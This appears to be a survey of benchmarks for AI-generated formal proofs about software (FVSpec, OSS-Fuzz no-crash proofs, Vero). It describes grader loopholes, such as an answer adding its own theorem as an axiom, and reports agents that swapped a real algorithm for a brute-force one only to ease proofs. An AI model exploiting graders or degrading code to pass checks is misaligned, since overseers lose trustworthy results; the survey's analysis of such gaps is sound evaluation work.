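These benchmarks use real projects, but mostly unusual ones. VeriSoftBench and VeruSAGE-Bench use only theorems that someone had already proved, so that every task has a known proof. The experts who wrote the verified software chose the specifications, divided the work into provable lemmas, and often shaped the code to make the proofs manageable. Nobody has done this work for an ordinary repository, so Opus's 94% success rate doesn't mean that it could verify 94% of the functions in one.

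Dalek Bench is a partial exception, because curve25519-dalek was an ordinary Rust library before anyone verified it in Lean. But the verification project covers only part of the library. It leaves out or rewrites code that Aeneas can't translate reliably, such as some code that relies heavily on iterators, Rust's usual way of going through a collection.

Most of the original proofs are also public, so models may have seen them in training. Xin and colleagues can't rule this out for VeriSoftBench, but they argue that memorization alone can't explain the results, because success falls as the chains of dependencies get longer. This is weak evidence, since complicated proofs might also be harder to recall.

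Yang and colleagues have a better test of memorization, because they received the Atmosphere code before its public release and the models could not have trained on it. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the Atmosphere tasks and 94% of the whole benchmark, and Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% and 81%. If memorized proofs had made a large difference, both models would probably have done clearly worse on Atmosphere. Sonnet's proofs also shared little text with the human ones.

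Some parts of Atmosphere had no finished proof that a model could have memorized. Sonnet 4.5 completed the proofs of 23 out of 25 such functions and also finished a file with ten unproved lemmas. Five lemmas in the file first needed changes to their specifications. One was a lemma that removing the first element of a sequence leaves no other copies of its value. The sequence [1, 1] is a counterexample, and Sonnet added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. The developers confirmed that all five changes were necessary.

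Atmosphere can't be used this way for newer models, because its code is now public. Developers have also begun to train on VeruSAGE-Bench itself. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a model whose training data came partly from three of the benchmark's projects, so its developers excluded 289 of the 849 tasks from their test.

New projects would solve the contamination problem, but the benchmarks would still depend on expert preparation. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can turn a goal for a whole system into the right specification for each function while also fixing bugs in the code. Vero, a benchmark in which the model writes both the code and the proofs, tests part of this ability.

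## Specifications taken from engineers' tests: FVSpec and the OSS-Fuzz proofs

Most software has never had a formal specification, but much of it has tests. Some tests check a general rule instead of a single example, and such a rule is already a rough specification. Two projects turned tests of this kind into theorems. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 9,415 Lean tasks made from Python tests on GitHub. The other project is a deployment, described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that programs built from 123 open-source libraries don't crash.

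FVSpec's theorems cover more of what the software should do than the OSS-Fuzz theorems, which rule out only crashes and similar failures. However, many of FVSpec's theorems are about an inaccurate Lean copy of the software, while the OSS-Fuzz theorems are about the compiled programs.

### Tests that contain a rule

An ordinary unit test compares the output for one chosen input with the right answer. In a *property-based test*, the programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input of a certain kind, and a library generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. The usual library for Python is Hypothesis. A property-based test for a Python version of the sorting function from the first section could look like this:

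```python
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort_list(xs):
    ys = sort_list(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate lists of integers, so it acts as a precondition. The two assertions match the two halves of `sortList_correct`, order and permutation. By default, Hypothesis tries about a hundred lists, while a proof would cover every list of integers.

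Rules like these can be too weak. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, illustrates the method with a sorting test that checks only the order, so a Python version of `alwaysEmpty` would pass it. The rules can also be wrong. Maaz and colleagues had Claude write property-based tests for popular Python packages, and one test required a function that computes the date of Easter to return a Sunday. The function returned other days for some years, which the maintainers said was intended because it also supports the older Julian calendar.

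A *fuzz test* needs even less from the programmer. A program called a fuzzer feeds random bytes to the software and checks for crashes. *Binary Coverage the Wrong Way* (Charlie, 2026) explains that early fuzzers had no other feedback, so they kept testing the same shallow code. If a program rejects every message that doesn't start with one particular 32-bit number, a random message gets through about once in 4.3 billion tries. Newer fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches. They save the inputs that reach new parts and try variations of them.

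A fuzz test mostly relies on an unwritten rule that the program must not crash on any input. Programmers can make the test stricter by adding assertions or by compiling the program with *sanitizers*, which *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (2025) treats as assertions that the compiler inserts automatically. One sanitizer stops the program when it reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. Without it, the program might keep running with bad data, and the fuzzer would not detect the error.

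### Collecting the Python tests

To build FVSpec, Dougherty and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that depend on Hypothesis and skipped those with restrictive licenses. From the rest, they copied the property-based tests and the project's own functions that the tests call. They collected 54,345 tests in 24 hours.

Most of these were copies. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, accounted for 39,386 of them, because at least 42 repositories contained all or part of its test suite. Only 24 of those repositories were named "pytorch". Dougherty and colleagues therefore ignored the repositories' names and compared the text of the tests, leaving out comments and differences in spacing. This left 8,314 distinct tests. The public release has 7,413, the ones for which they could extract the surrounding code a second time. (The project page, Galois' *FVSpec*, still gives an earlier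 figure of 11,039.)

The 7,413 tests come from 497 repositories, and no repository supplies more than 11.5% of them. The projects are ordinary software, including a date library, a database backup tool and a parser for US financial filings. Most of the projects are personal and have no stars on GitHub, so much of this software probably has few users.

The median test is 10 lines long. For 2,238 tests, the scraper also recovered project code that the test calls, and this code is typically about three times as long as the test. For the other 5,175, either the test calls only outside code, such as Python's standard library, or the extraction failed.

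### From a Python test to a Lean task

The translation follows the method of FVAPPS, except that people wrote the original tests. A parser first looks for the function under test and the other functions it needs. Claude then writes two Lean files, one containing the translated functions and the other containing a theorem for each assertion in the test, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean checks both files, and Claude uses the error messages to revise them until they pass or the budget runs out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 5,979 of the final tasks and Sonnet 4.6 wrote the other 3,436.

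This worked for 2,623 of the 7,413 released tests, or 35%. Those tests, plus 149 that can't be traced to the current release, produced the 9,415 tasks. There are more tasks than tests because the pipeline translated many of the duplicates separately, and Dougherty and colleagues kept every version that compiled. A test has 3.4 versions on average and as many as 15, so an average score over all the tasks counts some tests many times. Scoring only the version labeled as the best for each test would avoid this problem.

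Each task has eight theorems on average, which makes about 75,000 in total.

A theorem can pass Lean's checks and still be worthless. When Claude couldn't work out what a function returns, it fell back on `Unit`, a type that has only one value, written `()`. For the sorting function, the result would be something like this:

```lean
theorem sortList_check (xs : List Int) : sortList xs = () := by
  sorry
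```

The theorem is true of any function that returns a `Unit`, because `Unit` has only one value. The pipeline searches for statements of this form and removes them. Lean rejects other statements when it compiles the file, because they are ill-typed or use names that don't exist, such as `permutationOf` instead of `List.Perm`. A third filter removes theorems that Claude put in the file meant for functions. It misses some in 0.7% of the tasks, but the grader checks only the other file.

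None of these three filters checks whether a theorem matches the original Python test, and Dougherty and colleagues acknowledge that a theorem can pass all of them and still differ from it.

### Databases and clocks

Much of the Python code uses a database, a network connection or the system clock, and Lean has no counterpart to the particular ones that a project relies on. Claude translates the parts that the test is about and declares the rest as axioms. Suppose a function keeps only those login sessions that haven't expired. A Lean version could be:

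```lean
axiom currentTime : Nat

structure Session where
  expires : Nat

def live (now : Nat) (sessions : List Session) : List Session :=
  sessions.filter (fun s => now < s.expires)

theorem live_unexpired (sessions : List Session) :
    ∀ s ∈ live currentTime sessions, currentTime < s.expires := by
  sorry
```

The axiom introduces `currentTime` as some natural number and gives no other information about it. A proof can't depend on the actual time, so the theorem holds for any value of `currentTime`, which is what the engineer wants for this property.

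The translation doesn't work for properties that involve the passage of time. In the example, `currentTime` is one fixed number, so a function that reads the clock twice always gets the same answer. Dougherty and colleagues mention a test that a response arrives within 100 milliseconds, which can't become a meaningful theorem because the translation drops the timing.

A Python function may also have hidden side effects, such as writing to a log or storing results for later calls. Claude then translates the function as though it only computed a value, so the theorem may be true of the Lean version but not of the original.

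### Scores of 70% and 49%

Dougherty and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 on 100 tasks labeled easy and 100 labeled hard, and let the models use Lean while they worked. On average, the models solved 70% of the easy tasks and 49% of the hard ones. Since 62% of the whole benchmark is labeled hard, this suggests an overall rate of about 57%. These figures count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

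To solve a task, a model must replace every `sorry` in it, but it may prove that a theorem is false instead of proving it. A model can therefore get full credit on a task whose theorems are all mistranslated, as long as it shows that they are false. The benchmark calls a success "proved", but "resolved" would be more accurate. Dougherty and colleagues don't report how many successes relied on refutations.

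The grader also records any axioms an answer adds but doesn't fail the answer for adding them. An answer that added the theorem itself as an axiom would count as solved unless a reviewer noticed. FVSpec could compare the axioms before and after each answer, as s2n-bignum-bench does. It can't ban axioms altogether, because its own tasks use them for databases and clocks.

The labels "easy" and "hard" come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which predicted whether an agent could finish each task. Dougherty and colleagues compared its predictions with Sonnet 4.6's results and found that about 70% were right. The labels carry some information, since the models did 21 percentage points better on the easy tasks. But the models also solved about half of the tasks Haiku expected an agent to fail. Without results from human experts, it is hard to know how difficult either group is.

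### How well do the tasks match the tests?

Dougherty and colleagues measure the quality of a translation with a score called *structural faithfulness*. It compares the Python test with the Lean version on five points:

- the parameters
- their types
- the kinds of input that Hypothesis generates
- the assertions
- the functions that the test depends on

The overall score is a weighted average of the five, from 0 to 1, and the median task scores 0.65. The score compares the parts of the two versions and not their meaning, so this median doesn't mean that 65% of the tasks are faithful. Dougherty and colleagues call the score a heuristic and warn that a high one doesn't guarantee that the two versions are equivalent.

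One of the five parts of the score has a serious flaw, because it gives a task full marks for covering the functions its test depends on when the pipeline finds no such functions. This happened in 3,793 tasks, or 40%. Some of those tests may not have used any project code, but for others the pipeline failed to find the code, which raised the score.

Another problem is that in 41% of the tasks, the function under test is only a stub, with a name and a type but no working body. If `sortList` in the sorting task were an unknown function from lists to lists, nobody could prove or refute that its output is sorted, because some functions of that type sort and others don't. The only provable theorems would be those that hold for every function of that type, for example that `sortList` gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. So some of these tasks may be impossible, and others may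 have nothing to do with the Python function. Dougherty and colleagues mark the stub tasks so that users can leave them out.

The mean faithfulness score is almost the same for tasks with and without a working function, at 0.67 in one group and 0.68 in the other. Dougherty and colleagues take this to confirm that the quality of a specification doesn't depend on whether Claude managed to translate the function. It could equally mean that the score doesn't detect one of the most important differences between tasks.

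### A true theorem about the wrong program

Dougherty and colleagues describe one faulty task in detail. Its test comes from cap-tools, a Python project that processes alerts. The program stores alerts in an `AlertState`, a dictionary in which each entry has a unique key. An alert's key is its reference, which combines the sender, an identifier and the time of sending. The test feeds in a series of unrelated alerts and checks that the program holds all of them.

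In outline, the Lean version is:

```lean
structure Alert

def ingest (state : List Alert) (a : Alert) : List Alert :=
  state ++ [a]

theorem holds_unrelated (alerts : List Alert) :
    alerts.foldl ingest [] = alerts := by
  sorry
```

`foldl` starts with the empty list and applies `ingest` to each alert in order. Each step adds that alert to the end of the list, so the result is the original list. A short induction proves the theorem.

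But when two alerts with the same reference arrive in the real program, the second overwrites the first, so the dictionary has one entry where the Lean list has two. The real program also deletes entries when it receives an update or a cancellation, while the Lean list can only grow. And because an `Alert` in Lean has no contents, the theorem can't express that two alerts have the same reference.

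The Python test is correct because Hypothesis generates only alerts with different references. That precondition is in the code that generates the inputs, outside the body of the test, and the pipeline didn't give Claude that code. The pipeline also left out the real `AlertState`, because it had found no dependencies for this test. Claude had to guess how the program stores alerts, and it guessed a list. A faithful theorem would need a collection with keys and an explicit assumption that no reference occurs twice.

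This task has a faithfulness score of 0.75, well above the median, and Haiku labeled it easy. A model that proves the theorem gets full credit, even though the proof shows nothing about cap-tools.

Tolmach and Klaus describe a very similar mistake in a specification that a language model wrote for ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The real code replaces a server's old vote when a new one arrives, but the specification kept both. They also cite an experiment on graduate-level mathematics in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful. The numbers may not carry over to FVSpec, which covers a different subject, but they show that compiling is weak evidence that a statement is faithful.

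As a partial remedy, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the original program and its formal version on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. AEGIS filters its translations similarly. FVSpec could run this comparison for the 59% of tasks that have a complete Lean function. However, the comparison would expose the cap-tools mistake only if the inputs included repeated references or deletions, and the original test never repeats a reference.

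FVSpec has an advantage over VeriSoftBench and the other benchmarks made from verified projects. Nobody had formally verified the Python code, so in most cases there was no published proof for a model to memorize.

### From fuzz tests to theorems about compiled code

Anthropic and Theorem had no need to translate the libraries into Lean. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, which is a function that takes an arbitrary array of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that parses messages, it could look like this:

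```c
int fuzz_one(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  struct message m;
  if (!parse_message(data, size, &m))
    return 0;               /* the parser rejected the input */
  assert(m.length <= size);
  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function with millions of different inputs. Anthropic and Theorem instead turned the expected result into a theorem about the compiled program:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
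  if the machine starts with this program and this input,
  the program exits normally
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. The programs are RISC-V binaries, and the theorem relies on a formal model of the computer and of how Linux behaves. Claude proved the theorem in Rocq for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

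In the example, the theorem would guarantee that the parser never reads past the end of `data` and never records an accepted message as longer than the input. It would not guarantee that the parser reads any message correctly. A parser that rejected every input would satisfy the theorem, just as `alwaysEmpty` satisfies the weak sorting specification.

The statement is still worth proving because attackers often take over programs through memory errors in code that reads untrusted files. It also rules out reads outside a buffer, which the s2n-bignum correctness theorems do not rule out.

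*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' total length in its title. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. That is about 33 lines per instruction, compared with 11 for `bignum_copy` and more than 180 for the xv6 operating system, though the comparison is rough because the three sets of theorems differ in content. The proof assistant's kernel checks all 180 million lines, but people still have to review the theorem statements and the models of RISC-V and Linux.

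### Bugs, effort and stronger specifications

If a library has a bug that the entry point can trigger, the theorem is false and no proof exists. Trying to prove it can then reveal the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, now listed as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Others were logic errors. According to Anthropic, some bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

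Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies to the changed version. Library users benefit only once the maintainers accept the fix and the users install it. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the entry points that needed no changes, along with the specifications of those that Claude couldn't prove and the components that have to be trusted.

For the same reason, the 239 theorems aren't a benchmark score. A benchmark fixes its tasks in advance and counts failures as well as successes. In most benchmarks, the model also isn't allowed to repair the program when a theorem turns out to be false. The unproved specifications could still become good benchmark tasks, because each is a precise statement about real compiled code and has no public proof. Some may be false, so a grader would need to accept refutations too.

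EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. That is very fast compared with the seL4 proof, which took experts years, but elapsed time is a poor measure of cost because many agents can work at the same time. The human team was also sizable and experienced. Anthropic's post has 15 authors, including Nickolai Zeldovich, who had already used Claude to verify xv6.

Claude also proved some theorems that go beyond showing that code does not crash. OpenNET describes a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the common zlib compression format. A parser that rejected every input would fail this kind of specification.

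In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. Because the description could itself be wrong, the team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

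### What the no-crash theorems leave out

Each theorem covers the code that one entry point can reach. Any library functions that no fuzz test calls could still contain memory errors. The theorems also don't cover programs that call the tested functions in a different order.

The model of the computer also requires each program to run in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, and to be a *static* binary, a single file that includes all the library code the program uses. Most programs on an ordinary Linux system load shared libraries when they start, and many use several threads. The proofs don't cover errors caused by shared libraries, multiple threads or faulty hardware. They also assume that Linux responds to the program as the model describes.

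Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean very different things, and that systems with this label can still have bugs. It is fair to call these 239 programs "formally verified" only if the verified property is also stated.

Proofs about binaries do remove one source of error. A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler and the supporting code are correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that fuzzing the verified compression library lean-zip exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on. The proofs about lean-zip didn't cover the runtime. A theorem about a static binary covers the supporting code inside the file, and it holds even if the compiler made a mistake.

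The drawback is that the theorem applies only to RISC-V processors. Most servers and personal computers use x86 or ARM processors, which need completely different instructions from the compiler, so the RISC-V proofs don't automatically apply to them. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip presented a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, including its standard C library. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The work combined language models with guidance from human experts.

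In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified libsignal for ARM. Libsignal is the code that implements the Signal messaging protocol. Their specifications cover far more than the absence of crashes. They include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. A fuzz test contains no such rule, so a person had to guide an agent in writing the specifications before other agents wrote the proofs. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions.

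## Writing code and proof together: Vero

The repository benchmarks in the earlier sections give the model a finished program and ask for proofs about it. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, also have the agent write the program. Their benchmark has 43 repositories in Lean, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. (Zhe Ye also led the work on VERINA, which sets the same kind of task for single functions.)

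With 90 minutes per repository, the best agent completed 27 of the 43. It proved 87% of the specifications, but a repository with even one unproved specification doesn't count as completed. In a few completed repositories, agents had replaced the original algorithm with a much slower one that is easier to prove correct.

### Translating the repositories

Thirteen of the repositories come from projects already verified in Dafny, Verus or Rocq, including a blockchain deposit contract, a certificate checker and a floating-point arithmetic library. The other 30 come from ordinary Python projects, such as an RSA encryption package and the standard library's IP address module. The verified projects tend to be larger and supply 1,206 of the specifications. Concurrent programs are mostly missing because their specifications are hard to translate into a Lean project of moderate size.

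Language-model agents did the translation in stages, and a human curator had to approve each stage before the next began:

1. **Discover, select and plan.** The agent lists everything the source repository defines, chooses what to include and works out the dependencies. It then fixes the type of each Lean function and the layout of the modules.
2. **Translate.** Separate agents translate the modules in order of dependency. The curator reads every translated definition and sends back the faulty ones.
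3. **Write specifications.** Only the Python projects need this stage. The agent drafts specifications in ordinary language, based on the project's documentation and tests. After the curator has reviewed them, the agent writes the approved ones in Lean.
4. **Validate.** Automatic checks confirm that the project compiles and has the right structure, and a language model reviews whether the specifications express what they should.

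Each repository took a person between several hours and a few days of work, plus about $60 of model use. Vero has only 43 repositories, mainly because some never became good enough to release.

### A specification for any implementation

Ye and colleagues illustrate the format with a small bank. In slightly simplified form:

```lean
structure RepoImpl where
  createAccount : AccountId → Ledger → Ledger
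  accountExists : AccountId → Ledger → Bool
  getBalance    : AccountId → Ledger → Option Balance

def newAccountEmpty (r : RepoImpl) : Prop :=
  ∀ (a : AccountId) (l : Ledger),
    r.accountExists a l = false →
    r.getBalance a (r.createAccount a l) = some 0

theorem newAccountEmpty_holds : newAccountEmpty canonical := by
  sorry
```

A value of type `RepoImpl` is a complete implementation of the repository, with one entry for each function. An implementation `r` meets the specification `newAccountEmpty` if creating an account `a` that doesn't yet exist in ledger `l` gives an account with a balance of zero. (`some 0` is a balance of zero, while `none` would mean there is no balance to report.) The theorem is that `canonical`, the implementation under test, meets this specification.

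Vero's specifications apply to any implementation, unlike the theorem `sortList_correct` in the first section, which is about one particular function. The same specification can therefore be used for the benchmark's reference code and for code that an agent writes. An agent can also state, and perhaps prove, that no implementation could meet a specification.

A single condition like this allows incorrect implementations. If `accountExists` always returns true, the premise never holds and the implementation meets the specification trivially. An implementation that deletes all other accounts whenever it creates a new one also meets it. For the Python projects, Ye and colleagues therefore required several interacting specifications for each function. In the bank example, a second specification might require that creating an account leave all other balances unchanged.

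### Two modes, and no partial credit

In *proof-only* mode, `canonical` is the reference implementation, and the agent writes only the proofs. In *code-and-proof* mode, the agent gets the types of the functions and writes both their bodies and the proofs. All the specifications apply to the same `canonical`, so the agent can't use one version of a function for one proof and another for the next. If it changes a function to make one proof easier, it may break others elsewhere in the repository.

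A repository counts as solved only when the agent has proved every specification. An unproved specification might be the one that would have caught a bug, and in code-and-proof mode the proof may be missing because the agent's code violates the specification. Scoring by the percentage proved would also give a lot of credit for easy specifications. The grader puts the agent's work into a fresh copy of the repository and runs an axiom check and other tests for invalid proofs.

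The rule can be harsh. In a repository for Huffman coding, a compression method, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of the 127 specifications in proof-only mode. In code-and-proof mode it scored zero, because it left three functions unwritten and the project didn't compile.

### Proving that a task is faulty

A specification can be wrong even after a person has read it carefully, and an agent that fails to prove it then looks weaker than it is. Vero therefore has an audit, in which agents can submit machine-checked proofs that the benchmark itself has an error. For specifications `S` and `T`, the three forms of evidence are roughly:

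```lean
-- The reference code violates a specification.
¬ S canonical

-- No implementation can meet the specification.
¬ ∃ r : RepoImpl, S r

-- Each can be met, but no implementation meets both.
(∃ r, S r) ∧ (∃ r, T r) ∧ ¬ ∃ r, S r ∧ T r
```

The first form is a refutation like Aristotle's on VERINA. It applies only in proof-only mode, because in code-and-proof mode the agent writes the code, so a violation would not be evidence of a flaw in the benchmark. The other two forms apply in code-and-proof mode and cover every possible implementation. The third also works for larger groups of specifications. It requires that each specification can be met on its own, since otherwise a single impossible specification would make any group that includes it look contradictory.

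A successful audit proof flags the repository for human review. Before the release, the audit found 38 faulty specifications (1.4% of the total) in nine of the 43 repositories. Eighteen came from mistranslations, 16 of them in the Huffman repository. Another 17 lacked a condition on the inputs or the operations. Two did not match the reference code, and one directly contradicted another specification. Ye and colleagues fixed all of them before testing the agents.

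The contradiction was in the certificate checker, which decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification defined how the decoder should treat "=", which Base64 uses as padding at the end of a text. Another required the decoder to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the character table. That range includes "=", so no decoder could satisfy both specifications. GPT-5.5 found the conflict, which people had missed, and its proof is essentially one line about where "=" is in the table. The curators then excluded "=" from the range.

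Three specifications in a key-value store were impossible to meet. They were supposed to hold for any type of key but did not require the function for comparing keys to behave sensibly. One of them states that a strictly increasing list has no duplicates. If the comparison function always returns "less", then [5, 5] counts as strictly increasing despite the duplicate. GPT-5.5 used a comparison function that always returns the same result to prove that no implementation could meet this specification. The curators added the missing rules for comparisons.

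The third case was a library for bitmasks, which are strings of bits. The reference code violated seven of its specifications. Under three of them, the result of combining two bitmasks had to be as long as the first. But the code combines the bits in pairs and stops at the end of the shorter bitmask, so the result is too short whenever the second bitmask is shorter than the first. The curators added the condition that both have the same length.

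The other four compared the number of 1s in a bitmask with a limit, and failed for bitmasks so long that the count no longer fits in 64 bits. The curators' first correction was also wrong, and a second agent caught the error. After the final correction, the curators proved that the reference code meets all seven specifications. These proofs are much stronger evidence than another failed attempt to refute the specifications.

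Two agents did the auditing. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the faults and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, this overlap would suggest about 40 faults in total, so they would have missed only one or two. But they probably miss the same subtle errors, so the true number could be higher.

The audit detects specifications that require something false or impossible, but not those that require too little. If the bank had only the specification above, every form of audit proof would fail, because a correct bank satisfies that specification. Human reviewers still have to find the missing requirements.

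### Results after 90 minutes

Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at medium and very high effort in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. The agents could edit files and run Lean as often as they wanted. The table shows how many repositories each agent completed and what share of all specifications it proved.

| Agent | Code and proof: repositories | Specifications | Proof only: repositories | Specifications |
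|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 | 87% | 25 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 60% | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 65% | 6 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 47% | 2 | 46% |

The two ways of scoring don't always rank the agents in the same order. In code-and-proof mode, GPT-5.5 at medium effort proved more specifications than Claude Opus 4.8 but completed a quarter as many repositories. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to very high roughly tripled the cost and increased the number of completed repositories from two to 27, while the share of proved specifications rose by only about a third. Completed repositories increased so much partly because proving the last few specifications in a repository changes its result from failure to success.

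At very high effort, GPT-5.5 left 16 repositories unfinished in code-and-proof mode. Six of these were at most four specifications short, and it completed all six in proof-only mode, which brought its total across the two modes to 33 different repositories. No other agent completed any of the remaining ten in either mode.

Most of these ten repositories were not close to being solved, but the result for one depended on a grading rule. In a repository for Base58, a text format used by Bitcoin, the grader accepted GPT-5.5's proofs for 25 of the 53 specifications in code-and-proof mode. It rejected the other 28 proofs because they used Lean's compiler to check a finite list of cases without having the kernel check the result. A benchmark that accepted such proofs would have counted this repository as solved.

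The time limit also affects scores, especially for the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 ended its code-and-proof runs with 1,095 unproved specifications, 1,074 of which it had not attempted. It was still writing proofs when time ran out, so its score partly measures how fast it works.

Contamination is less of a concern than in most benchmarks because nobody had published the proofs in Lean. The 13 verified projects have public proofs in other languages, which a model might have adapted. But GPT-5.5 completed only seven of those 13, compared with 20 of the 30 Python projects. The verified projects are also larger, so the lower completion rate doesn't rule out that the public proofs helped.

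### One missing lemma can block many specifications

In several repositories, all the agents fail on the same specifications. If they just hadn't reached these, different agents would fail on different ones. The clearest example is a smart contract that works like a piggy bank. In both modes, all the agents proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same six. The 17 are about a single call, for example that only the owner can smash the piggy bank. The six are about any series of transactions, for example that the balance recorded in the contract always matches the one on the blockchain. Proving these six takes an inductive invariant, which the models also struggled to find for the Anvil controller in VeruSAGE-Bench.

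One successful proof, by GPT-5.5, concerns the deposit contract, which summarizes the deposits people send it in a tree of hashes. One of the contract's specifications requires that processing a batch of deposits adds the right values to the contract's record. Proving this directly by induction on the number of deposits fails, because each step also requires that the contract is still in a valid state after the previous deposit and that the height of the tree and two other settings haven't changed. GPT-5.5 therefore used induction to prove a stronger statement that includes these facts.

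GPT-5.5 wrote 99 helper lemmas for this repository, and its proofs total 6,052 lines. With those lemmas, many of the specifications can be proved in a few lines. For example, the proof that two trees with the same height and the same leaves have the same root hash only cites a helper lemma, whose own proof is 94 lines long. In an earlier round of testing, GPT-5.5 had failed on seven of the contract's 79 specifications because it lacked a single lemma about how the tree changes when it gains a leaf.

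The same pattern appears in most of the completed repositories. In 80 of the 82 successful runs across all agents and both modes, at least one helper lemma served two or more specifications. In the median run, the helpers made up more than 70% of the proof text. Ye and colleagues conclude that agents need to build a library of shared lemmas to complete a repository. But without the same figures for failed runs, we can't tell how much sharing lemmas contributed to success.

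A specification has lemma depth zero if its proof uses no helper lemmas, depth one if it uses a helper that needs no others, and so on. Ye and colleagues measured the depths in GPT-5.5's successful proof-only runs at very high effort, then checked how the other runs did on the same specifications.

| Depth in GPT-5.5's proof | Proved in other runs, code and proof | Proved in other runs, proof only |
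|---|---|---|
| Zero | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| Four or more | 50.6% | 39.1% |

The depths come from one model's proofs, and some specifications may have shallower ones. The method also leaves out every repository that GPT-5.5 didn't complete in proof-only mode. Still, it compares runs on the same specifications, and its result is consistent with the VeriSoftBench finding that theorems with longer chains of dependencies are harder.

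If organizing lemmas is the bottleneck, a system that organizes them explicitly should help. CoCo-Prover records which proofs depend on which lemmas and can propose a lemma that several proofs need. Yao and colleagues tested it on Vero in proof-only mode, with up to eight hours and $60 per repository. It completed 26 repositories with Gemini-3.5-Flash and 23 with GPT-5.6-Terra, while ordinary coding agents with the same models completed three and one, respectively.

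The ordinary agents' scores are surprisingly low, so this support may be weaker than it looks. GPT-5.5 completed 25 repositories in 90 minutes with the same kind of agent, but the models and grading procedures were different, so it isn't clear why the scores differ. Yao and colleagues tested CoCo-Prover without its lemma planner only on 30 single-function tasks, where its successes fell from 30 to 27 and the cost rose by 42%.

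### Changing the code when a proof gets stuck

Agents in code-and-proof mode could change their code when a proof was too hard, but they seldom did. They usually settled on an implementation in the first half of the run and spent the rest on proofs.

Claude Opus 4.8 lost a lot of time this way in a repository for polynomial arithmetic. It wrote its own version of a small function that the specifications also define, and then needed a lemma stating that the two versions always agree. Of the 76 files of rough work it left behind, 16 contain attempts at this lemma. It could have avoided the problem by copying the specifications' definition into its code, since the lemma would then have been true by definition. It proved only 17 of the repository's 48 specifications.

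The freedom to choose the code helped the strongest agent slightly. At very high effort, GPT-5.5 completed eight repositories only in code-and-proof mode and six only in proof-only mode. For all the agents together, however, success in only one mode was more common in proof-only mode (17 cases) than in code-and-proof mode (13).

### Slower code that is easier to prove

When agents used this freedom, they sometimes chose much simpler algorithms. Ye and colleagues describe five cases, in three repositories, where an agent replaced the reference algorithm with simpler code.

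Three of the five are in munkres, a Python package that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The 409-line reference code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best assignment without trying all of them. A proof that its answer is optimal has to show how each intermediate step brings the algorithm closer to the best assignment. In proof-only mode, all four agents proved the same 12 of the 19 specifications and failed on the other seven, which are about optimality and cost bounds.

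In code-and-proof mode, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at both effort levels wrote a program that lists every possible assignment and picks the cheapest. The proof that the chosen assignment is optimal is a fairly simple induction over the list, and all three agents completed the repository. But 20 workers and 20 jobs have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible assignments, so checking a billion per second would take about 77 years.

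The other two cases are milder. GPT-5.5 replaced a handwritten merge sort with the one in Lean's library, which comes with proofs that it sorts correctly. The replacement loses little or nothing, and GPT-5.5 completed that repository in both modes anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 used the same library function to merge linked lists and proved all 109 specifications, compared with 81 in proof-only mode.

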